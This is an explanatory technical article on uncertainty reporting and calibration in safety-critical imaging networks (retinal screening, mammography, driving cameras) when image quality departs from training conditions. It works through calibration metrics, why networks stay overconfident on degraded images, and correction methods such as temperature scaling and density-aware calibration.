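# Uncertainty Reporting in Safety-Critical Imaging When Image Quality Departs from Training Conditions

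## What does it mean for an imaging system to report its uncertainty?

Hospitals use neural networks to grade retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, and vehicle makers use them to find pedestrians in camera images. A network learns from labelled example images and returns an answer for any image it receives, however poor the quality. An uncertainty report is any further output that indicates how far a user can trust that answer. These reports matter most where a wrong answer can injure someone. They are hardest to get right when images differ from those the developers used for training and tuning, for example because of blur, glare, fog, a new scanner or a software upgrade.

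Suppose a screening clinic photographs a patient's retina and the system returns "no disease needing referral" with a confidence of 0.93, where confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. A nurse uses this number to decide whether to send the patient home or have an ophthalmologist look at the picture. Now suppose a car's camera system returns "pedestrian" at 0.55 on a road at dusk. The driving software has a fraction of a second to decide whether to brake, without a person checking the number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) discusses similar cases. It argues that the car should rely more on its other sensors when the detection network cannot confidently establish whether the road is clear, and that a doctor should take over when a diagnosis network has low confidence. Both rules work only if confidence is lower on the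 images that the network gets wrong.

A system that chooses among categories usually reports its uncertainty as a probability. *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (2021) gives the standard deviation as the equivalent for a continuous quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead. Systems that label every pixel can produce an uncertainty map, a second image that marks the doubtful regions. In the road-scene maps in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), uncertainty was concentrated along the edges of objects and on objects far from the camera. Other systems return a prediction set, a list of answers built to contain the true one at a stated rate. A system can also abstain and pass the case to a person or a fallback, or issue a degradation alert, which warns that the sensors or the perception software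 can no longer perceive the scene well enough. Abstentions and alerts do not include a number, but they usually depend on whether a number crosses a threshold that someone chose.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with the frequency of being right: of the answers given at 90%, 90% are correct. Formally, for every confidence level c,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

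Nobody can check this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and a test set is finite. Practitioners therefore group test predictions into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

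Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total number of predictions, and acc_m and conf_m are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. The following invented figures are for a classifier tested on 1,000 clean images and then 1,000 blurred ones.

| Images | Number in bin | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 600 | 0.95 | 94% | 0.01 |
| Clean | 400 | 0.70 | 68% | 0.02 |
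| Blurred | 500 | 0.95 | 75% | 0.20 |
| Blurred | 500 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.20 |

ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.014 on the clean images and 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20 on the blurred ones. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 62.5%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.825. Real networks often show this pattern on poor images.

Calibration is therefore a property of a model on a particular stream of images. If one in twenty test images is blurred and the rest are clean, ECE over the whole set is 0.023. A developer could fairly call that system well calibrated, but its confidence on blurred images is 20 points too high, so the good average gives little protection to a patient whose scan is blurred. Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026) make the related point in *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* that calibration describes a population or subgroup, whereas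 uncertainty quantification concerns an individual prediction.

ECE has technical weaknesses too. As Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, point out, the result can depend on how the analyst draws the bins, and it is sensitive to small test sets. It also averages over good and bad bins. For high-risk uses Guo and colleagues describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any one bin. The Brier score needs no bins at all:

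$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_{ik}-y_{ik}\right)^2$$

In this formula, p_ik is the probability the model gives answer k on image i, and y_ik is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. With two possible answers, an image contributes 0.02 if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and 1.62 if it gives the wrong answer that probability. The score depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a worse Brier score in fog does not by itself show which one got worse.

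An accurate network can still be poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016 on the same set of small photographs. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. However, *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer architectures, including vision transformers, were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

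### Why a calibrated figure may still be useless

A binary classifier that is right on 90 of 100 images and assigns a confidence of 0.9 to all 100 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But its wrong answers have the same confidence as its right ones, so no confidence threshold can separate them.

Error-detection AUROC measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. When confidence is always 0.9, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. Another classifier with the same accuracy gives 80 answers at 1.0, all correct, and 20 at 0.5, of which ten are correct. Its ECE is also zero, but its AUROC is 0.94, and a clinic that has a doctor check the 20 doubtful images can catch all ten errors. Unlike ECE, the Brier score differs between the two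 classifiers. It is 0.18 for the first and 0.10 for the second.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) treat calibration and ranking as independent requirements and ask which one a given use needs. A rule such as "send the least certain 20% of cases to a person" needs only good ranking. The nurse who reads 0.93 as a probability needs calibration, and so does a car that combines camera probabilities with those from other sensors. They also warn against judging a model by AUROC without its accuracy, since a model can raise its AUROC by making extra mistakes that are easy to spot.

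Confidence scores can also remain partly useful for ranking answers when a loss of image quality makes a threshold unreliable. In the blurred example, answers with 0.95 confidence are still right more often than answers with 0.70 confidence. If each group shares a single confidence value, AUROC falls from 0.73 to 0.63, which is still above chance. A hospital that used clean images to set a threshold, accepting every answer above 0.9, would expect 6% of the accepted answers to be wrong, but on blurred images 25% would be wrong.

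### Uncertainty from the image and from the training

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its source, using two terms that Kendall and Gal popularized in computer vision. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise inherent in the observations, for instance from the sensor or from motion, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model fits, which enough data will remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the example of a weather forecaster. She can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, which is aleatoric uncertainty, or she can estimate the chance at 20% but be unsure of that estimate for lack of data, which is epistemic uncertainty.

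A degraded image can raise both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When a patient's movement blurs a mammogram, the blur may smear tiny specks of calcium until no reader could tell whether they are there. More training cannot remove this aleatoric uncertainty. A network trained on sharp mammograms also has little basis for interpreting smeared tissue of any kind, but training it on labelled examples of blurred mammograms would reduce this epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) notes that reducing aleatoric uncertainty may require another source of data, such as a more reliable clinical test. In imaging, that could mean a repeat scan or a second sensor.

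There is only weak evidence that a system can report the two separately and so point to the remedy. Kendall and Gal claimed that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar images, but their own results are mixed. When they tested a depth-estimating model on indoor pictures from a different dataset, its aleatoric measure barely changed (0.485 to 0.461) while its epistemic measure rose from 2.78 to 4.87. When they gave indoor pictures to a model trained to label road scenes, the epistemic measure rose from 1.36 to 11.8 thousandths, but the aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Both tests used unfamiliar scenes, not degraded ones. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) list Kendall and Gal's claim among several misleading implications of the two-way split, which they think is too simple for all the quantities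 researchers attach to it. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which aleatoric estimators detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and epistemic estimators predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones. It recommends choosing whichever estimator serves the practical task, such as abstention.

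Whether there is "enough data" also depends on where the data come from. Another position paper, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025), counts the shift between training and test data as a separate component of epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves why this shift matters. Suppose a hidden fact determines the right answer under condition B, but all the training examples come from condition A, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to that fact. More examples from A, however many, leave the uncertainty about B at one bit, while a single labelled example from B removes it.

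The construction is extreme, since real images from an old scanner carry some information about a new one. Young also works out an intermediate case, where a small share of the training data comes from B. Uncertainty then falls, but if that share is one in 10,000, a training set much smaller than 10,000 examples barely reduces it. For a hospital with a new scanner, a modest labelled sample from the new machine may be more useful than a very large archive from the old one.

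### How images change

A distribution shift is any difference between the images a system processes in use and those its developers trained and tuned it on. Image degradation is a shift that removes or obscures information. A better scanner can cause a shift without degradation, because its sharper images differ from those in the training set. Shifts can arise at every stage between the scene and the image file.

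| Stage | Medical example | Road example |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The patient moves; a cataract clouds the view of the retina | Fog, low sun, darkness |
| Optics | Poor focus, a smudged lens | Water or dirt in front of the camera |
| Sensor | Noise in a low-dose X-ray | Noise at night, saturation from headlights |
| Processing | New reconstruction or sharpening software | Altered exposure control or noise reduction |
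| Compression | Lossy files from a remote clinic | Heavily compressed video |
| Operator | Poor positioning, wrong scan settings | Camera misaligned after a repair |

Changes in image processing are easy to overlook. In their mammography tests, Roschewitz and colleagues trained on ordinary two-dimensional images from one scanner model. Their shifted test sets contained images from five other models, as well as "C-view" images from the same model, which software synthesises from a three-dimensional scan. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about brain MRI, where performance depends on software that strips away the skull, corrects uneven brightness, aligns the brain and rescales its intensities. Upgrading the software for any of these steps can change what the network receives, even if the scanner stays the same.

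Image quality can change suddenly, as with a software upgrade or a burst of sunlight, or gradually, as dirt builds up on a lens, a detector ages or staff habits shift. In a hospital, a sudden change often appears as a step in the records that staff can match to a date, but on the road it may be over in seconds. Gradual change is harder to notice because each day's images resemble the previous day's. Staff who compare this week only with last week can miss it indefinitely, so they need a fixed reference set from when the system was tuned.

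Statisticians also classify shifts by whether the relation between images and their correct answers changes. Under covariate shift, that relation stays the same and only the mix of images changes. Jaeger and colleagues apply the term to images that still belong to one of the training categories, including those affected by corruptions such as blur or by a change of scanner or clinical site. Severe degradation fits this definition less well, because the image may no longer show whether the patient has the disease, even though the true answer has not changed. Clinicians call a medical image ungradable when it is too poor to read reliably.

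A change in prevalence, or how common each answer is, can spoil calibration even with no loss of image quality. Suppose a system detects 90% of diseased cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. In a test set where half the patients are ill, 90% of its positive calls are right. In a screening population where 5% are ill, only 32% are right, so if the system still assigns them a confidence of 0.9, that confidence is far too high. Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a balanced research dataset cannot by itself support a claim about screening.

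In practice, these changes occur together. The chest X-ray and retinal datasets that Roschewitz and colleagues used differ from their training sets in scanner, population and prevalence, and the retinal images come from equipment ranging from high-quality scanners to mobile phone cameras. A rise in calibration error on such data shows that confidence has become unreliable, but we cannot attribute all of the rise to image quality.

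## Why does confidence stay high when image quality falls?

A network learns from its training images how strongly each visual feature indicates each answer. It gives the feature the same weight in later images, even when lower image quality has made the feature unreliable. For example, a small dark spot is good evidence of bleeding in a sharp retinal photograph but may be noise in a grainy one, and the network weighs it the same in both.

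*Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration* (Hekler, Brinker and Buettner, 2023) illustrates the result with skin-cancer classifiers. On a picture from Barcelona, where their training images came from, the classifiers were right with high confidence. On a picture from a hospital in Sydney, which used different equipment and processing, all of them were wrong, and only the version with the paper's own correction had low confidence. We cannot infer from one picture chosen as an illustration how often this happens, but a small calculation shows why it can happen.

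### A worked example with one feature

Suppose a network reduces each image to one number x, such as the contrast of a suspicious spot. Diseased images average +1 and healthy images average −1, and the two are equally common. Noise scatters x around these averages in a bell curve with standard deviation s. The log-odds of disease, meaning the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of health, are then

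$$\log\frac{P(\text{diseased}\mid x)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2x}{s^2}$$

The same x is weaker evidence when there is more noise. If the training images have noise s = 0.5, the best rule for the log-odds is 8x, and training pushes the network towards it. If a new scanner then doubles the noise to s = 1, the correct rule becomes 2x, but the network still uses 8x. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)), so at x = 0.5 the network reports 98% when the correct probability is 73%.

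The extra noise puts more values of x on the wrong side of zero, where the answer is wrong, so accuracy drops from 97.7% to 84.1%. Mean confidence drops only from 97.7% to about 96%, because the noise also pushes many values further from zero, and the network gives high confidence to any x far from zero, whatever the cause. If a clinic accepts every answer with at least 98% confidence, it accepts 85% of images from the old scanner, and about one in 600 of those answers is wrong. With the new scanner it still accepts 76% of images, but one in 11 of the accepted answers is wrong.

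A change of scanner can also make a network underconfident. A network trained at s = 1 and used at s = 0.5 is right 97.7% of the time, but its mean confidence is about 85%.

In this example, the extra noise does not change how the answers rank by confidence, and dividing the network's log-odds by four would correct every probability. Temperature scaling, explained in the next section, makes this kind of correction, but it requires knowing the right divisor for the new images. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) derives a similar rule for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. For those networks, a single slope, calculated partly from the signal-to-noise ratio, gives the direction of the error and the exact divisor. The correction requires estimating accuracy without labels, and the author found that existing ways of doing this were not yet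 good enough on real data. Image networks are even harder to correct because they combine many features, which degradation may weaken unequally.

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes overconfidence on shifted images to networks' reliance on high-frequency patterns, meaning texture and other rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Weather, lighting and sensor differences alter these patterns more than they alter an object's overall shape. This explanation fits noise and blur well, but it fits dark or washed-out images less well because their coarse contrast changes too.

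### Has the relation between image and answer changed?

The chance of disease given x alone differs between the two scanners. At an x of 0.5, it was 98% on the old scanner and is 73% on the new one, so this is not covariate shift, which would leave that chance unchanged.

The answer can be different when the whole image is considered, because grain is visible across the entire picture. A clean image and a grainy image that both have x = 0.5 are then different inputs, each with its own fixed probability of disease. A network that estimated the noise level from the background could apply 2x/s² and be right on both. But if every training image was clean, the network had no grainy examples from which to learn this. Software that smooths away the grain makes the problem worse, because it can remove the evidence of noise without restoring the lost detail.

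Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, take the whole-image view and give varying lighting as an example of covariate shift. They prove that calibration on the new images matches calibration on the old ones if and only if, at each confidence level, the images that receive that confidence have the same average true probability in both sets. In the scanner example, the 98% group used to contain clean images with an average true probability of 98%, but now contains grainy ones with an average of 73%. Calibration can therefore fail even when the relation between the whole image and the answer stays the same.

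Calibration does not always worsen when the inputs change. Dong and colleagues construct a case in which the inputs move from one side of zero to the other and the calibration error stays the same, because the confidence and the true probability are both symmetric about zero. Overconfidence depends on whether the images that now share a confidence level are harder than those that shared it before, so a change of input alone is not enough to predict it.

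### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large class of networks does not automatically become less confident outside the training data. Confidence can therefore stay high on degraded images that lie outside that data.

A ReLU is a simple unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the pixel values. Now take an image x and multiply all its pixels by a growing factor α. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled image eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the score for class k is

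$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^{\top}x + a_k$$

where v_k and a_k are constants for that region. The class with the largest v_k^⊤x, call it k*, pulls ahead of the others at a steady rate. The final step of the network, the softmax, exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k^*}\exp\!\left(-\alpha\,(v_{k^*}-v_j)^{\top}x + a_j-a_{k^*}\right)}\;\longrightarrow\;1 \quad\text{as } \alpha\to\infty$$

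The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU, as well as average and max pooling. It holds for almost every starting image, provided that no two classes have identical v_k in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing the scores by a fixed number delays the rise toward certainty but does not prevent it. The result does depend on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also show that a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on distance from the training examples, approaches equal probabilities for all classes far from those examples.

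The theorem's remaining condition is that inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. To test how much this matters, they scaled up random noise until networks trained on four standard image collections reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%. For the network trained on photographs of house numbers, the median scaling factor was 28.1, which would leave about 96% of the pixel values at their maximum. The test shows that extreme confidence is possible within the valid pixel range, but the images are so unusual that we can infer little from it about ordinary fog or blur.

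Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, question whether scaling up an input is a useful model of unfamiliarity. A handwritten digit with brighter pixels is still a digit, and they argue that two-dimensional plots mislead intuition because scaling is the most obvious way to create an outlier in them. The theorem also does not cover some other network designs. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves, for two classes, that replacing single weight values with a bell-curve distribution keeps confidence far from the training data under a limit below one. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, divides a layer's values by their own spread, which breaks the linearity the proof relies on. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) goes further, claiming in its title that one such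 layer is enough for stable behaviour. The theorem is best read as a warning that nothing in an ordinary ReLU network forces confidence down on unfamiliar inputs.

### Familiar features from unfamiliar images

A network can also be overconfident without extrapolating. It converts each image into a list of internal features, and its last layer computes the answer from those features alone. Two very different images can produce nearly the same list. In the one-feature example, a clean image and a grainy one can both give x = 0.5, and no calculation that uses only x can distinguish them.

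Training encourages this overlap because it rewards only features that help separate the training classes, so a classifier can discard other information. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the discarded information may be what distinguished shifted images from familiar ones. Researchers call the resulting overlap feature collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates it to neural collapse, the tendency of trained networks to map images of the same class to similar or identical features.

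For a two-dimensional demonstration in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two clusters of points and then gave it a grid of unrelated points. The network mapped the whole plane onto a single line and placed a marked point from an empty area among the training data. When they constrained the network to preserve distances approximately, the point remained separate from the training data.

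They also compared image models that measure uncertainty by distance in feature space. The models learned to classify small photographs of objects and were then tested on distinguishing these from photographs of house numbers. The score was AUROC, here the probability that an unfamiliar image receives higher uncertainty than a familiar one. One method scored 0.498 without the distance constraint, which is chance, and 0.959 with it, although its accuracy on familiar images was high both times (93.6% and 95.7%). The two versions used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. These models are also an extreme case because their training objective directly encourages collapse.

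Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much overlap matters in ordinary classifiers. They trained a standard network on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar images. Confidence-based scores reached a mean AUROC of 88.4%, while a score based on the density of training data in feature space reached 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2-point improvement to errors in the softmax step, mainly extrapolation. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points short of 100% to overlap, since neither score can detect an unfamiliar image whose features resemble those of the training data.

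Overlap was the larger cause for three of the collections in this average, but extrapolation was the larger cause for the networks trained on handwritten digits and on clothing. The attribution assumes that the density estimate was good, because any error in it counts as overlap. Networks first trained on a large general image collection showed almost no overlap, but they were tested on tasks such as telling pets from satellite pictures. A blurred retinal image resembles a sharp one far more than a pet resembles a satellite picture, so overlap is probably a bigger problem for degraded images than these figures suggest.

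### When confidence does fall

Confidence often falls on unfamiliar images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets, including photographs with artificial corruptions. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to drift towards a constant. For a classifier, this means predicted probabilities close to each class's share of the training set, which is the best guess without seeing the image.

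Their explanation is that a network's weights respond to a narrow set of patterns, which unfamiliar images match less well. The internal features these images produce therefore shrink from layer to layer, until the output depends mostly on constants built into the network. Pearce and colleagues describe the same effect as filtering, in which the network responds to the patterns that distinguish its classes, and an image without those patterns produces weak features and low confidence.

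The one-feature example can show both outcomes. In each row of this table the network keeps its original rule, 8x.

| Effect of the change on x | Class averages | Noise | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±1 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| More noise | ±1 | 1 | 84.1% | 96% |
| Weaker signal, same noise | ±0.5 | 0.5 | 84.1% | 92% |
| Signal and noise both shrink | ±0.1 | 0.1 | 84.1% | 70% |

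The network is equally accurate in the last three rows, but it is overconfident in two of them and underconfident in the other. Confidence depends on the size of x, while accuracy depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. Degradation tends to lower confidence when it removes features and to keep confidence high when it creates or imitates them.

Kang and colleagues found both effects in a single model that estimated people's ages from photographs of faces. Blur shrank the model's internal features and moved its predictions towards the constant. Impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture, enlarged the features and moved the predictions away from the constant. The estimated age rose as the noise increased. The authors suspect that the model had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, but they are not sure, and they cannot yet predict in general when predictions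 will drift towards the constant.

Even when the drift occurs, it may not produce a useful warning. Kang and colleagues measured how far outputs were from the constant answer but did not measure calibration, so confidence in their tests could have fallen and still been too high. The constant answer can also have high confidence. If 95% of the patients in a screening system's training set were healthy, a photograph too poor to yield any features would push the system towards "healthy" at 0.95. A clinic that accepts every answer above 0.9 would then clear that patient.

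## How do the main methods produce and correct a confidence figure?

Developers can rescale the scores of a trained network, change how it is trained, or combine several predictions for the same image. These methods differ in what they require and in how many times a network must process each image, which largely determines their speed and running cost.

| Method | What the developer needs | Network passes per image |
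|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Held-out labelled images | 1 |
| Density-aware calibration | Held-out labelled images, stored features of training images | 1, plus a search |
| Energy-based calibration | Held-out labelled images, a small set of unrelated images | 1 |
| Label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss | Retraining | 1 |
| Expectation Consistency Loss | Retraining with unlabelled images from the new conditions | 1 |
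| Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration | Retraining, with a frozen early copy of the network | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | Several separately trained networks | 1 for each network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network trained with dropout | 1 for each random run |
| Test-time augmentation | A choice of image alterations | 1 for each altered copy |
| Evidential network | A different output layer and training loss | 1 |
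| Full Bayesian averaging | Many sampled settings of the weights | 1 for each setting |

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every class score, or logit, by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and a T of 2 changes these to 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. The order of the answers stays the same, so the correction does not affect accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. With only two possible answers, it also leaves the ranking of images by confidence unchanged, so error-detection AUROC stays the same even if calibration improves.

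To find T, the developer keeps the network's weights fixed and uses labelled images that the network did not train on. The developer chooses the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log p over these images, where p is the probability given to the true answer. Guo and colleagues introduced the method as a simpler version of Platt scaling, which fits an offset as well as a slope. A single parameter is hard to overfit, and applying it takes one division per logit.

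More flexible corrections include histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling with one temperature per class. Histogram binning replaces every confidence in a bin with the share of correct answers in that bin on the held-out images. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as confidence rises. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) mentions the per-class variant, but its own method is a different one, also distinct from the similarly named loss described below. Guo and colleagues state that the methods they compare rest on the assumption that the training, held-out and test images all come from the same distribution.

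This assumption fails in the one-feature example. A temperature of 4 corrects every probability on the grainy images from the new scanner, but on clean images it lowers a justified 98% at x = 0.5 to 73%. A clinic that accepts only answers with at least 98% confidence would then accept answers for about 3% of clean images instead of 85%.

If T is fitted on held-out images that are half clean and half grainy, the best single value is about 2.6. The network then reports 82% at x = 0.5 for both kinds of image, which is too low for the clean ones and too high for the grainy ones. An early attempt to make temperature scaling more robust added artificial noise to the held-out images before fitting. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) reports that this worked well only when the test images were also degraded, and that on ordinary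 images it left calibration worse than no correction.

### A separate temperature for each image

In the one-feature example, the ideal correction would use a temperature of 1 for clean images and 4 for grainy ones. Applying it requires some measurable sign of whether an image is clean or grainy.

Density-aware calibration uses the distance to the training images as this sign. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, reason that a network which has seen few similar images cannot make reliable predictions. Their method first stores the features that the training images produce at several layers of the network. When a new image arrives, it measures at each layer l the distance s_l from the image's features to those of the k-th nearest training image. A weighted sum of the distances gives the temperature:

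$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l(x)$$

The developer fits the weights on ordinary held-out images by minimising the squared error between the probabilities and the true labels. The layer weights must be positive because a negative weight would raise confidence on outliers. In an invented example with one layer, suppose w_0 is 0.6 and w_1 is 2. A clean image at distance 0.2 gets a temperature of 1, and a blurred one at distance 0.9 gets 2.4, which lowers a confidence of 98% to 84%. The rescaled logits can then go through ordinary temperature scaling or another correction.

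The method has to store the training features and search them for every image. Tomani and colleagues reduced this burden by using only selected layers and, for the large ImageNet collection of photographs, 1% of the training images. In their tests on clean and artificially corrupted photographs, adding the distances to existing corrections typically lowered average ECE by about 5–40%. The fitted weights were concentrated on a few layers, which never included the logits. This fits the previous section's account of feature collapse, because earlier layers can retain signs of degradation that the last layers have discarded.

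Energy-based calibration looks for the sign in the logits. Kim and Kwon use a quantity called free energy:

$$F(x) = -\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}$$

Free energy retains information that the softmax removes. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, −1 and −2, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, but their free energies are −4.07 and −2.07. Training tends to lower the energy of correct answers, so a higher free energy suggests a less familiar image or a wrong answer.

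The method starts from the ordinary fitted temperature. It then draws two curves from a calibration set, showing how free energy is distributed among correct answers and among wrong ones. A new image's position on these curves determines two amounts, which the method multiplies by two fitted parameters to raise or lower the temperature. The calibration set includes a small number of images unrelated to the task, for which Roschewitz and colleagues used pictures of textures. Every answer on such a picture is wrong, so the fit has examples on which confidence should be as low as possible. To separate the effect of these images from that of the energy formula, they also added them to the calibration sets of simpler methods. The extra images made those methods more robust too.

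Neither method can recover information the network has discarded. If everything after the first layers depends only on x, a clean and a grainy image with x = 0.5 have identical logits and free energy. Density-aware calibration could still distinguish them, but only if it used a layer where the grain was visible. Noise may also lower free energy, which the free-energy method would tend to treat as a sign of reliability. Kang and colleagues found that impulse noise enlarged a network's internal features, and in a classifier, larger features could produce larger logits and therefore lower free energy.

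### Changing how the network trains

Guo and colleagues suggest that ordinary training produces overconfidence because a network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can still reduce the training loss by becoming more confident. In their experiment on small photographs in 100 classes, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting the log-likelihood, so its probabilities got worse as its accuracy improved.

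Label smoothing removes some of this incentive by making the training labels less certain. With C possible answers, it replaces the label vector y, which has a 1 for the true answer and 0 elsewhere, with

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\lambda)\,y + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

Roschewitz and colleagues used λ = 0.05. For a retinal network with five grades of disease, this sets the target at 0.96 for the true grade and 0.01 for each of the others. Raising the confidence above 0.96 on a training image therefore increases the loss.

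Entropy regularisation leaves the labels alone and rewards spread-out predictions. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the answers, and the training loss becomes the usual one minus α times the entropy, with α often set to 0.1. Focal loss instead reduces the weight of images that the network already handles well. For an image whose true answer has probability p, the loss is

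$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With γ = 3, the factor in front is 0.125 when p is 0.5 and 0.001 when p is 0.9, so raising an already high confidence lowers the loss very little.

All three methods require retraining but add no computation in use. They also lower confidence in much the same way whatever the image quality. In the one-feature example, if a network fitted smoothed labels exactly with λ = 0.05, its confidence at x = 0.5 would be 96% instead of 98%. This is hardly an improvement on the grainy images, where the right figure is 73%. The best strength depends on how badly the new conditions affect the network, and developers cannot tune for images they do not have, so Roschewitz and colleagues fixed their values for all datasets. They also concluded that these training methods are unnecessary when the developer applies a correction such as temperature scaling afterwards.

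### Two proposals from 2026

A hospital that installs a new scanner soon has many images from it but no confirmed diagnoses for them. Expectation Consistency Loss uses these unlabelled images in training. Dong and colleagues derived it from their condition that old and new images should have the same average true probability at each confidence level.

1. The network processes a batch of labelled old images and a batch of unlabelled new ones.
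2. An extra output layer, trained on the old images, estimates the true probability of each answer for every image.
3. The method groups the images by the confidence the main output gives them and averages the estimates in each group, separately for old and new images.
4. It adds the differences between the old and new averages to the usual training loss.

With bins j, the added loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{ECL}} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} w_j\left\lVert \hat{E}_{\text{old},j} - \hat{E}_{\text{new},j}\right\rVert$$

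Here Ê is the average estimate in the bin and w_j is the share of new images in it. Hard boundaries between bins would prevent the network from learning from this loss, so each image belongs partly to several bins. A batch of 60 images spread over 15 bins leaves about four in each, too few for a reliable average, so Dong and colleagues keep running averages for each bin and update them gradually during training.

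The tests used three collections of digits, with one treated as new and the other two used for training. When the new images were photographs of house numbers, ECE for a small network fell from 61.9% to 21.5%. The older unsupervised methods in the comparison gave ECEs from 23.7% to 63.7%. For two larger networks, ECE fell from 68.2% to 36.8% and from 80.8% to 38.4%. Accuracy changed by about two points at most. These improvements are large, but a confidence figure that is wrong by 20 to 40 points on average is still of little use. A version that had labels for the new images had an ECE of about 1%, which supports the earlier point about the value of a labelled sample.

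The method assumes that the relation between the whole image and its answer stays the same. It also depends on the extra output layer, which learns to estimate the true probabilities from old images only. In the scanner example, an extra layer given only x would estimate 98% at x = 0.5 for both grainy and clean images. The old and new averages at that confidence would then match, so the loss would produce no correction. The method can help only if the features preserve enough of the difference between the scanners and the extra layer converts that difference into the right probabilities. Collecting images and retraining also take time, so the method suits a new scanner better than a sudden burst of glare.

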